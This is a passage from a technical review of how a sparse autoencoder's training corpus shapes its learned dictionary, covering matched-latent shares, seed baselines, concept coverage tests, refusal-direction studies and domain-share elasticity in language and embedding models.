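For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline was only 9–11% on the Pile, FineWeb and self-generated text. Even a complete change of dictionary would lower the matched share by only about ten percentage points, so one could hardly detect a corpus effect from it. Cho and colleagues trained these SAEs on 150 million tokens, and longer training might give a more useful baseline.

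They don't report what share of latents match between corpora, but they have released their trained SAEs. Their GPT-2 experiments covered five corpora, including OpenWebText and TinyStories, with two seeds for each. Someone could therefore match a Pile SAE from one seed with a FineWeb SAE from the other, which would avoid shared initial weights.

Comparisons with other teams' SAEs are harder to interpret. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes domain-specific SAEs for Gemma 2 and uses the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope's latents to them, once by decoder and once by encoder. Most latents with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match. Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs separately, so a latent could lack a match because of differences in the training procedure, the initial weights or the text.

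### Good reconstruction despite few matches

Cho tested each SAE on 10,000 sequences from each dataset. SAEs trained on one web-based corpus reconstructed activations from the other web-based corpora fairly well. The explained variance stayed close to 1, although the squared error and the damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions were two to three times as large as on the SAE's own corpus. SAEs trained on TinyStories performed poorly on other text. Cho concluded that combinations of latents remain consistent across corpora even where individual latents don't match.

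Two dictionaries can cover the same space without sharing any latents. Suppose that dictionary A has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and B has three with the directions

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

The directions in B are also at right angles to one another and have length 1. The largest cosine between a latent in A and one in B is 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. But both dictionaries can reconstruct the vector $(1, 1, 2)$ exactly, with strengths of 1, 1 and 2 in A and 2/3, 5/3 and 5/3 in B.

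The dictionaries differ on sparser inputs. A reconstructs $(1, 0, 0)$ with one latent. B would need strengths of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 for an exact reconstruction, but SAE activations can't be negative. Its best reconstruction uses $b_1$ and $b_2$ and leaves an error of 1/9 of the squared length. Something similar may explain why Cho's SAEs had larger errors on other corpora. If the latents suit the text less well, each token needs more of them, but TopK still allows only 16.

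Another possible explanation for the good reconstruction is that the matched latents fire most often and most strongly, so a small matched share could account for most of the reconstruction. Weighting each latent by its energy, as in the transport method of Suvorikova and colleagues, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

High explained variance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because massive activations can put most of the variance along one direction. If that direction holds 90% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly but captures only half of the rest would still have an explained variance of 0.95. The two- to threefold increase in error is therefore more informative.

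In the larger study, Cho and colleagues tested SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets and found that even web corpora are not interchangeable. The SAE trained on FineWeb damaged the model's predictions considerably more than the one trained on self-generated text, which performed about as well as the one trained on the Pile.

### Five data mixtures in two embedding models

Peng and colleagues used a corpus swap to test their recovery principle. They worked with Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, models that turn a whole text into one vector. Their SAEs had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per text. The texts came from 13 datasets, mainly of questions and answers, which the researchers combined in five ways:

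- Wikipedia: six datasets built from Wikipedia, with 42.2 million texts.
- Non-Wikipedia: six other datasets, with 20.1 million texts.
- Random 1 and random 2: the same twelve datasets divided at random into two groups of six, with 37.3 and 24.9 million texts.
- Full: all twelve datasets and a multilingual one, with about 90 million texts.

Depending on the mixtures and the embedding model, 26–59% of latents had a match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. When each latent could belong to only one pair, the largest possible set of pairs covered 25–57% of latents, which means that few matches were ambiguous.

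Matching by activation gave shares of 22–49% for the Gemini model and 29–61% for the Nvidia model. Peng and colleagues calculated each share using texts from one of the two mixtures. They searched only a shortlist of candidates for each latent, so an exhaustive search could have found more matches.

#### Principal components as a comparison

To check whether similar data would make any two sets of directions match, Peng and colleagues repeated the test with principal components. These are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the data's variance they capture. At most 15% of them matched across mixtures, and the median was 1%. Peng and colleagues infer that similarity between the mixtures can't fully explain why the SAEs agree.

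This is reasonable, but principal components are a fragile baseline. When many components capture nearly equal variance, a slight change in the data can mix them and give quite different directions. The low shares show that directions fitted to similar data don't automatically match, but not how many SAE latents would have matched on unchanged data.

#### What the random split can show

The random split is a flawed control for the effect of content because Peng and colleagues assigned whole datasets to the two groups, and a few of these are very large. Based on the dataset sizes they give, Wikipedia-based datasets supply 84% of the texts in random 1 and 44% in random 2. The random groups therefore also differ in content. Comparing how well their dictionaries match with how well the Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia dictionaries match would understate the effect of content. Shuffling individual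 texts before dividing them would give a proper control.

The mixtures also overlap. Only two of the ten pairs among the five mixtures, Wikipedia with non-Wikipedia and random 1 with random 2, have no datasets in common. At the other extreme, the datasets shared by Wikipedia and random 1 make up 74% of the Wikipedia mixture and 84% of random 1. The upper end of the 26–59% range could come from a pair like this, where the corpus has changed very little.

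#### The missing baseline

Peng and colleagues measured seed baselines for the Gemini model on the full mixture, but not at 16,384, the width they used for the corpus swap. Dictionaries trained from two seeds shared 91.8% of latents at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. If the baseline falls steadily with width, it is between 54.5% and 87.0% at 16,384. The lowest cross-corpus share, 26%, would then be 0.30–0.48 times the baseline, and the highest, 59%, at least 0.68 times. These estimates are rough because the cross-corpus shares come from both embedding models and several mixtures, while the baselines come from one model and one mixture.

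#### Which latents match

The theory predicts that matched latents are the ones common in both corpora. Peng and colleagues tested this on the two pairs without shared datasets. For each latent in one dictionary, they measured how often it fired strongly on each mixture, then used the lower of the two frequencies to predict whether the latent had a match in the other dictionary.

The prediction worked well. In pairs of one matched and one unmatched latent, the matched one had the higher number 84–93% of the time, depending on the model and the direction of the comparison. Leaving out latents that never fired strongly on one of the mixtures made little difference.

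However, frequent latents are easier to match even when the corpus stays the same. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths trained on the full mixture. At widths of 16,384 and above, they could use frequency alone to identify which latents had matches in all the wider dictionaries 80–92% of the time. So the cross-corpus result is compatible with the theory but doesn't isolate the role of the second corpus. A better test would compare latents that are equally common in their own training corpus to see whether those rarer in the other corpus match less often.

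### Why the two studies differ

The choice of corpora probably explains much of the gap between Cho's 6–29% and Peng and colleagues' 26–59%. Peng and colleagues used no corpus as narrow as TinyStories. Cho's pairs without TinyStories have shares of 24% and 29%, close to the lower end of Peng and colleagues' range. Correcting for the seed brings the two studies closer. Those two pairs then have ratios of 0.43 and 0.54, while Peng and colleagues' range starts somewhere between 0.30 and 0.48. Peng and colleagues' higher shares may partly reflect the overlap between mixtures.

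Training time may also contribute to the differences between dictionaries. Peng and colleagues trained each of these SAEs on 2.05 billion vectors, going through the non-Wikipedia texts about 100 times. Cho's dictionaries were still changing between 100 and 400 million training tokens. Unfinished training adds differences unrelated to subject matter, and the baseline correction removes them only approximately.

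The two studies also examined different kinds of vector. Cho's SAEs reconstructed a vector for every token, including punctuation and pieces of words. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2 latents for such fragments are often unstable even between seeds. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole passage, mainly to place texts on related subjects close together. An SAE trained on these vectors may need fewer latents for fragments and more for topics that appear in many datasets. Nobody has tested this by running the same corpus swap on both kinds of model.

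Differences in method don't explain the gap between the two studies. Cho's nearest-counterpart rule is more lenient than one-to-one matching at the same threshold, and shared initial weights would raise the shares further. Peng and colleagues set the seed separately for each run. Their procedure would probably have lowered Cho's shares and widened the gap.

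## Checking which known concepts each dictionary contains

An auditor may care less about how many latents match than about whether both dictionaries can detect a request for help with a crime, for example. Coverage, the fraction of a fixed list of concepts that a dictionary represents, addresses this more directly than the matched share. The 29% matched share between the Pile and RedPajama doesn't show whether any particular concept disappeared when Cho changed the corpus.

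Researchers can test whether a dictionary contains a concept by checking whether one latent tracks it, whether a few latents together predict it, or whether a few decoder directions add up to a direction already known to represent it. These tests can give different results for the same dictionary.

### One latent per concept

The strictest test looks for a single latent that fires when the concept is present and stays off otherwise. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, measure this with the F1 score. If $A$ is the set of examples that contain the concept and $F$ the set on which the latent fires, then

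$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A latent that fires on 80 of 100 passages about immunology and on 20 other passages has precision, recall and F1 of 0.8. F1 depends on the share of examples that contain the concept. A latent that fires on everything has an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples contain the concept, but only 0.02 if 1% do. Both dictionaries therefore need to be tested on the same labelled examples.

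A single-latent test can miss a concept that the dictionary has split across several latents. Suppose half the code in the examples is Python and half is Java, and the dictionary has a perfect latent for each language but none for code in general. The best F1 for "code" is then 0.67, because each language's latent fires on only half of the code.

Peng and colleagues found a real case of this in their SAEs for Gemini embeddings. At a width of 512, one latent fired on 88–100% of words in each of four groups that begin with "a" ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). At a width of 2,048, the corresponding latent still fired on every "ah" word but on only 24–39% of words in the other three groups, which had latents of their own. Much wider SAEs recovered the "a" concept better again. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the narrower SAEs use more latents per text, so a difference in sparsity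 between two dictionaries could make a concept look missing from one of them.

### Several latents per concept

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, train probes on a small number of latents as follows:

1. Run the labelled training prompts through the model and the SAE, and record the latents' strengths at the last token.
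2. For each latent, calculate the average strength on prompts with the concept and on prompts without it.
3. Keep the $k$ latents for which these two averages differ most.
4. Train a classifier on those $k$ latents and measure its performance on separate test prompts.

Comparing the scores at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ helps to distinguish a split concept from an absent one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that in ReLU SAEs, combining several latents gave the best score for 13 of 15 concepts in image and text embeddings. But across both ReLU and TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15. A single-latent test could therefore favour one architecture for reasons unrelated to the corpus.

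Width also affects the result. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports probe accuracy on eight datasets for GPT-2 SAEs of different widths. Accuracy varied with width in a complex way that differed between datasets, so a simple formula can't correct for unequal widths.

If both dictionaries fail on a concept, the model may not represent it. A probe trained on the raw activation vectors can check this. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains probes on the SAE's reconstruction and on its full set of latents. If a probe can read the concept from the raw vectors but not from the reconstruction, the SAE has lost it. If a probe can read it from all the latents but not from five of them, the dictionary spreads it over many latents.

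### Rebuilding a known direction

Some concepts have a known direction in the model's activation space. The usual way to find one is to average the activations on examples with the concept, average those on examples without it, and subtract. Call the resulting vector $r$. Passing both sets of examples through the SAE gives a reconstructed version:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between that latent's average strengths on the two sets. The SAE's constant offset cancels. The cosine between $r$ and $\hat{r}$ measures how well the whole dictionary preserves the concept's direction, and the relative error $\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2 / \lVert r \rVert^2$ also accounts for its length.

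To measure sparsity, one takes the $k$ latents with the largest $|\Delta_i|$, finds the linear combination of their decoder directions that best approximates $r$, and records the relative error. With a single latent, this error is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the latent's decoder direction and $r$.

The test is informative only for small $k$, because $d$ independent directions can rebuild any vector in a $d$-dimensional space. It also assumes that $r$ captures the concept. If the examples with and without the concept differ in some other way, $r$ will contain that difference too.

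### Choosing the list and the examples

Researchers should settle the list of concepts before looking at either dictionary. If they compile it by browsing dictionary A's latents, A will cover nearly all of it by construction. A list drawn from corpus A's subject matter also favours A, though less strongly. A third source, such as an encyclopaedia's categories or an existing benchmark, is safer.

A neutral list of concepts can still be a poor test for some SAEs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* gives the example of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, which measures absorption with concepts such as "this word starts with x". Such concepts are of little use for testing an SAE trained on medical text. One solution is to choose the same number of concepts from each of several subjects and report coverage by subject.

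The labelled examples can be misleading too. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for harmful intent using harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. One of the latents that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. In a comparison of SAEs trained on different corpora, this mistake would have favoured whichever SAE had the better question-mark latent.

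#### Why the best of many latents looks too good

When a dictionary has thousands of latents, some will match a concept's labels by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents unrelated to a concept, and each fires on a random half of the examples. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, a typical latent predicts the label correctly 50% of the time, but the best will be right about 64% of the time. With only 20 examples of each kind, the best will be right about 80% of the time.

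On new examples, the accuracy of these latents would return to about 50%. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the latent and its threshold on one set of examples and scoring them on another. *Beyond SAEs* likewise chooses latents for image categories from 50 training images per category, then scores them on a separate split. This precaution matters most for rare concepts. *SPARC* (2025) reports the loss of the best single latent for each of 432 image labels, and required only 50 positive examples per label.

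Scores can be inflated by different amounts in two dictionaries even if their widths are equal. If one corpus leaves more latents dead, the dictionary trained on it has fewer chances of an accidental fit. A separate test set removes this problem, though scores near the pass mark will still vary with the sample.

### Counting concepts in two dictionaries

Suppose the list has 200 concepts and a concept passes if its best latent has an F1 of at least 0.8 on the test set. The invented results below are for SAEs trained on corpora A and B:

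| | In B | Not in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Not in A | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

A's coverage is 60% and B's is 55%. Together they cover 140 concepts and share 90 of them, an overlap of 64%. If each dictionary had covered as many concepts as it does now, but independently of the other, they would share about 66, an overlap of 40%.

A covers 10 more concepts than B, but this difference could be due to chance. A alone covers 30 concepts and B alone covers 20, so if the concepts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7. Related concepts are not independent, however. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* deals with this by grouping its 113 labelled tasks into 60 families and resampling whole families to calculate an interval. It compared two training objectives, but the same method would suit a comparison of two corpora.

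Like a matched share, the overlap needs a seed baseline. Two SAEs trained on corpus A with different seeds might overlap by only 75%, partly because concepts with an F1 near 0.8 can pass in one and fail in the other.

Coverage can stay high when the matched share is low, because a probe on a few latents can still find a concept that one dictionary has split. In a related example, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newly trained dictionary recovered the same directions as an existing one for broad medical categories, the chapters of a standard list of diagnoses. Broad categories were chosen because absorption affects fine-grained concepts most.

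Conversely, two dictionaries could share most of their latents but differ on the few dozen concepts an auditor needs. This difference would barely lower the share of matched latents, but checking both dictionaries against a list that includes those concepts would reveal it. Coverage doesn't measure latents that correspond to no concept on the list, however, and these may be most of the dictionary.

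### The refusal direction in chat and web SAEs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of one concept across two corpora in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, both in the middle of the residual stream of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. Each was a ReLU SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The team also put the Pile text into the model's chat format as user messages.

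Each SAE performed better on its own corpus:

| SAE's corpus | L0 on chat | Variance explained on chat | L0 on the Pile | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 57 | 81.2% | 71 | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75 | 75.4% | 63 | 80.8% |

The concept was refusal. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Kissane and colleagues calculated this direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, as the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last token of the prompt.

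The chat SAE's reconstruction of this direction had a much higher cosine similarity with the original than the Pile SAE's did, even though the chat SAE used fewer latents per token on chat data. Its reconstruction was also far sparser. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reach a lower error than the chat SAE reached with one.

In the chat SAE, the two latents that contributed most to the refusal direction fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the Pile SAE, the top contributor often fired at the end of an assistant's reply, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb".

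The researchers then removed each dictionary's closest latent to the refusal direction from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent suppressed refusals more than removing the Pile latent did, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. This is evidence that the chat latent corresponds to something the model uses.

Another SAE was trained on the users' instructions from the chat data, without the replies. It had just 100 million training tokens but beat the Pile SAE on the cosine test and many of the other tests. The advantage of chat data therefore didn't depend on the replies, which other language models had written, or on having more text.

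#### Crossing two models with two corpora

Kissane and colleagues also trained a Pile SAE and a chat SAE on the base model, Qwen before chat training. They tested how well all four SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction from the chat model. The base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and its closest single latent was also closer to the direction. For this concept, the choice of text mattered more than which version of the model produced the activations.

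That comparison is a fair guide for choosing how to train an SAE, but it doesn't measure how much the model matters in general. The base and chat versions share most of what they learned, so swapping them is a much smaller change than swapping web text for conversations. An unrelated model might have no corresponding direction.

#### How far the result generalises

The study covers one concept in one small model, and the researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of model version and training text, so they could not measure how much results vary between random seeds. But the chat-trained SAEs did better in both versions of the model, so the seed is unlikely to explain the difference.

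The choice of concept is a bigger limitation. One of the researchers had already noticed that a Gemma Scope SAE, trained on pretraining text, needed many latents to represent refusal, so the Pile SAE was likely to fail on it too. Refusal is also closely tied to one of the two corpora, because the refusal direction comes from instructions to a chatbot. The result shows that changing the corpus can turn a concept from one clear latent into a scattered combination, but not how many concepts on a neutral list would change in the same way.

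### Later tests on standard tasks

Smith and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025 in a larger model, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts. The researchers either trained new SAEs on conversations or continued training the original ones on conversations, then tested how well single latents from both kinds detected harmful intent. Continued training significantly improved the best single-latent probe.

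Changing the training text closed only about half the gap to a probe on the raw activations, which distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even on new kinds of prompt. With five or more latents, the SAE probes nearly matched the raw-activation probe on familiar kinds of prompt but still did worse on new ones. The corpus was therefore only part of the reason the original SAEs lacked a clear latent for harmful intent. Retraining from scratch and continued training gave similar scores, as did a version with the same total number of training steps, so extra training doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

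Cho and colleagues used a wider range of tasks to compare SAEs trained on the Pile, on FineWeb and on text that each model had generated itself. Across six models and three classification tasks, the self-generated text gave the best result in 12 of 18 cases. It did so in all six cases on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, but in only half of those on the other two tasks.

These probes used the SAE's reconstructed activations, averaged over all tokens, rather than a small set of latents. They measure how much task-relevant information survives the SAE, but a dictionary could preserve that information without having a latent for grammar or any other concept tested. CoLA's labels are also unreliable. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single latent that indicated grammaticality about as accurately as the official labels.

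No one seems to have done a full coverage comparison yet, with a neutral list of many concepts, SAEs from several corpora and a seed baseline. One could run the single-latent and $k$-latent tests on the SAEs that Cho and colleagues released, without training new SAEs.

### Task-specific and general SAEs in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues used a much narrower corpus and a task that researchers already understood. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that the model relies on the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues used these three properties as their list of concepts.

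The researchers trained some SAEs only on sentences of this kind and others on OpenWebText. Both groups of SAEs had many latents with an F1 above 0.8 for one of the properties or a combination of them. A test of single latents would therefore have found relevant concepts in both groups' dictionaries.

They then replaced the activations of parts of the model with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct name. The task-specific SAEs preserved most of this preference, while the OpenWebText SAEs did not. The OpenWebText SAEs were also worse for editing a property, such as which name the model treats as repeated. Finding a latent that tracks a concept is therefore not enough to show that the dictionary preserves the information about that concept that the model uses.

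The F1 results are exploratory. For each latent, Makelov and colleagues chose the best-fitting interpretation from a large set that included combinations of names and positions. This raises the scores, just as choosing the best of many latents would. Because they searched for a description of each latent rather than a latent for each concept, the results don't show how many of the concepts the dictionary contains. The researchers also acknowledge that they imposed the list of properties and that the model could be using others.

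### How often a concept must occur

Templeton and colleagues found a simple relation between how common a concept is and whether the dictionary has a latent for it. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase naming each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then generated a description of what each latent responded to, and a human judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

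They applied this test to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100–200 concepts in each category, and estimated how often each name appeared in the training text. Common elements almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. For all three of their SAEs, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was slightly below

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{n_{\text{alive}}}$$

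where $n_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that aren't dead. This is roughly one mention per million tokens for the smallest SAE, one per 2.7 million for the middle one and one per 12 million for the largest. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided.

If the rule holds when the corpus changes, it predicts which concepts will disappear from the dictionary. Suppose a town's name appears once per 2 million tokens in corpus A and once per 100 million in corpus B. An SAE with 12 million live latents would probably have a latent for the town if trained on A but not if trained on B. An SAE trained on B would need about 100 million live latents to have an even chance of containing one.

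Kissane and colleagues attribute their result to harmful instructions being much rarer in the Pile than general text about harm. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, the rule would require a concept to occur about once per 33,000 tokens. This is a large extrapolation from Claude's much wider SAEs, but it suggests why a narrow SAE trained on web text would have no latent for refusals.

The test has some weaknesses. Templeton and colleagues counted names by searching for the exact word, so "lead" the verb counted as lead the metal. A missing latent also doesn't mean the information is missing. They found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest SAE, although Claude could list every borough. A dictionary without a latent for New York City could still represent it by combining latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

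The most serious problem for a corpus comparison is that the SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in one was generally rare in the other. As Templeton and colleagues point out, the missing latents could therefore reflect how often a concept appeared in Claude's pretraining data, and not only how often it appeared in the SAEs' training text. Oversampling a topic in the SAE's training text while leaving the model unchanged would separate the two effects.

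## Counting how many latents go to each domain

An SAE trained on more medical text may gain latents for diseases it didn't cover before, or split the diseases it already covered among more latents. Either change would raise medicine's domain share, the fraction of the dictionary's latents that belong to medicine. To measure this share, researchers need a rule for deciding which latents are medical, and different rules can give quite different counts.

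### Assigning a latent to a domain

Many rules start from firing rates. Let $\rho$ be a latent's firing rate on medical text divided by its rate on all other text. If medicine makes up a fraction $p$ of the evaluation text, the fraction of the latent's activations that fall in medical text is

$$a = \frac{p\rho}{p\rho + 1 - p}$$

A rule can set a cut-off for either $\rho$ or $a$. Suppose a latent fires four times as often in medical text as elsewhere. On an evaluation text with five equal domains, 50% of its activations are in medicine. With twenty equal domains, the figure is 17%, although the latent hasn't changed. The ratio $\rho$ doesn't have this problem, but it is unreliable for rare latents. If 2,000 latents have no preferred domain and each fires three times on the five-domain text, about 16 of them will fire only in medicine by chance. Requiring a minimum number of activations avoids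 most of these errors.

*AudioSAE* (2026) uses a statistical test to assign latents in SAEs for audio models to speech, music or environmental sound. A latent is assigned to a domain if it fires significantly more often there than in the others. Its frequency can be measured as the share of short frames or of whole recordings in which it fires, and the equivalents for text are tokens and documents. A latent for the word "patients" might fire on few medical tokens but in most medical documents. A significance test alone is too lenient for large samples. With a million tokens from each domain, a latent that fires on 1.1% of tokens in one and 1.0% in the other would easily pass.

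Rules designed for one kind of domain may not suit another. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) considers only latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language, then selects those whose firing rate is close to its maximum in only one language. A latent for French can fire throughout a French text, but a latent for one disease would rarely fire on 10% of medical tokens. The SAE's architecture matters too. The original method assumes a TopK SAE, so *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) adapts it to JumpReLU SAEs by adding a filter that keeps only the 200 strongest latents on each token.

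Researchers can instead have a language model describe each latent from the passages that activate it most, then sort the descriptions by subject. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sorts descriptions by keyword into categories such as punctuation and grammar, and labels a description "mixed" if it fits several. Sorting by subject would also need a "mixed" category, since a latent for "cell" could activate on text about biology, prisons and spreadsheets.

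The description also depends on which passages the language model is given. *Resurrecting the Salmon* lists a Gemma Scope latent for "Image and Imaging in Medical Contexts", with two example passages, both medical. The latent may respond to images of every kind, but medical passages alone can't show whether it does.

### Domain share and its weights

Let $m_j$ be 1 if latent $j$ is medical and 0 if it isn't, and let $w_j$ be the latent's weight. The medical share is

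$$D = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With equal weights, this is the plain fraction of latents. Dead latents have no domain, so it is best to leave them out and report their number separately. Many live latents, such as those for commas, also belong to no subject, so the subjects' shares needn't add up to 1.

The share of latents in a domain describes what the dictionary contains. Weighting latents by firing rate or by energy (average squared strength) describes how much the SAE uses them, and can change the result considerably. Suppose 600 of 16,384 live latents are medical, or 3.7%. If the medical latents fire on 0.1% of tokens on average and the rest on 0.4%, the share weighted by firing rate is only 0.9%. If the medical latents are also twice as strong when they fire, the share weighted by energy is 3.7%.

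Weighted shares can also depend on a small part of the dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that in the median SAE it examined, 3.3% of latents accounted for half of total activation magnitude. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that would be about 540. Moving a few very active latents from one domain to another could change the weighted share more than adding hundreds of rarely active ones.

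#### Scoring each SAE on its own corpus

Two SAEs should be evaluated on the same text, because different texts can make identical dictionaries look different. Suppose medical text makes up 5% of corpus A and 20% of corpus B, and both SAEs have learned the same dictionary. A quarter of the active latents are medical on medical tokens, and none are on other tokens. If every token activates the same number of latents, the medical share of latents, weighted by firing rate, is 1.25% on corpus A and 5% on corpus B, a fourfold difference that comes entirely from the evaluation text.

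Plain counts can go wrong in the same way. The latent that fires four times as often in medical text has 17% of its activations in medicine on corpus A and 50% on corpus B. With a cut-off of 50%, it would count as medical only in the SAE trained on corpus B. Descriptions written from each SAE's own corpus have a similar bias, because more of the passages from corpus B are medical.

### The elasticity of a domain's latents

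The elasticity of the medical latents measures how strongly their number responds to the amount of medical text. If medical text rises from a fraction $p_A$ of the corpus to $p_B$, and the number of medical latents from $n_A$ to $n_B$, it is

$$E = \frac{\ln(n_B/n_A)}{\ln(p_B/p_A)}$$

As an invented example, suppose medical text rises from 5% to 20% of the corpus and medical latents from 600 to 1,500 of 16,384. The text has quadrupled and the latents have increased by a factor of 2.5, so

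$$E = \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 4} \approx 0.66$$

An elasticity of 0 would mean that the number of medical latents stayed at 600 however much medical text the corpus contained. An elasticity of 1 would mean that the number rose in proportion to the amount of medical text, to 2,400. Medicine's share of the latents would still differ from its share of the text, because it started with 3.7% of the latents and 5% of the text.

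If the dictionary's width is fixed and no latents are dead, 900 extra medical latents leave 900 fewer for everything else. The number of non-medical latents falls by about 6%, from 15,784 to 14,884, while non-medical text falls from 95% of the corpus to 80%. The losses may not be spread evenly across domains. If most of them fell on law, an auditor interested in law would have a worse dictionary even though the share of legal text had fallen only slightly.

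Errors in the two counts affect the elasticity more when the share of medical text changes less. If retraining with a new seed changes each count by about 5%, the standard error of the elasticity is about 0.05 when the share quadruples, but about 0.39 when it rises only from 5% to 6%, which makes the result nearly useless. The estimate also applies only to the range tested. With a constant elasticity of 0.66, an SAE trained only on medical text would have about 4,300 medical latents, or 27% of its dictionary. That may well be too low, although a purely medical SAE still needs some general latents. Two of the ten examples that *Resurrecting the Salmon* lists from its own medical SAEs are for negation and for words such as "except". Nobody seems to have counted how many latents in such an SAE are medical.

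### New concepts and finer splits

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature and $N$ is the width. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features lie at right angles, which is not true of real activations. But the model gives two separate reasons why more medical text would produce more medical latents.

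In the first case, each feature is either present or absent, and one latent represents it perfectly, so the best dictionary has one latent for each of the $N$ most common features. More medical text brings more medical features into the top $N$, so the new latents represent new concepts. If the frequency of the feature at rank $i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the elasticity is about $1/(1+\alpha)$, as long as medicine is a small part of the dictionary.

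The value of $\alpha$ is unknown. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5–0.7, based on how firing rates decline with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs, which would give an elasticity of 0.59–0.67. This estimate seems to contain an error, because the firing rates follow a power law in rank with a decay exponent of 0.57–0.74, and in the model that exponent is $1+\alpha$, not $\alpha$. Setting $1+\alpha$ to the measured values would give an elasticity above 1. A second estimate, which Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative, would give an elasticity of 0.75–0.93.

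In the second case, a feature has many possible values, like the points on a circle, and additional latents represent it more and more finely. If the loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, the best allocation is

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

The elasticity is then $1/(1+\beta)$, and all the new latents are finer splits of a feature the dictionary already had. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial spheres of 6–8 dimensions, $\beta$ was roughly 0.05, which gives an elasticity of 0.95. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, at which point the elasticity would fall to 0.

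Michaud and colleagues consider the varying distance more realistic but don't settle which case describes real SAEs. If large numbers of latents divided up one feature very finely, we would expect many of them to point in nearly the same direction as another, but the team found few such latents in Gemma Scope. Coarser splits, such as separate latents for two types of diabetes, could still be common.

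An elasticity of 0.66 therefore doesn't show how many medical concepts the dictionary gained. A fixed list of concepts can help. If SAE A has latents for 200 of 500 listed medical concepts and SAE B for 260, the elasticity of coverage is only 0.19, which suggests that most of the extra latents are finer splits. One can also check each medical latent in B individually. If a medical latent in A fires on nearly all the same tokens and on many others, the latent in B is probably a narrower version of it. If no medical latent in A fires on those tokens, the one in B is probably new.

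### Anthropic's oversampling experiment

In September 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team reported an attempt to change a dictionary's contents by adding text on one topic. They had found few latents specific to a dangerous area of biology in their largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, which had 34 million latents. The most relevant latents it contained covered dangerous or illegal activities more broadly.

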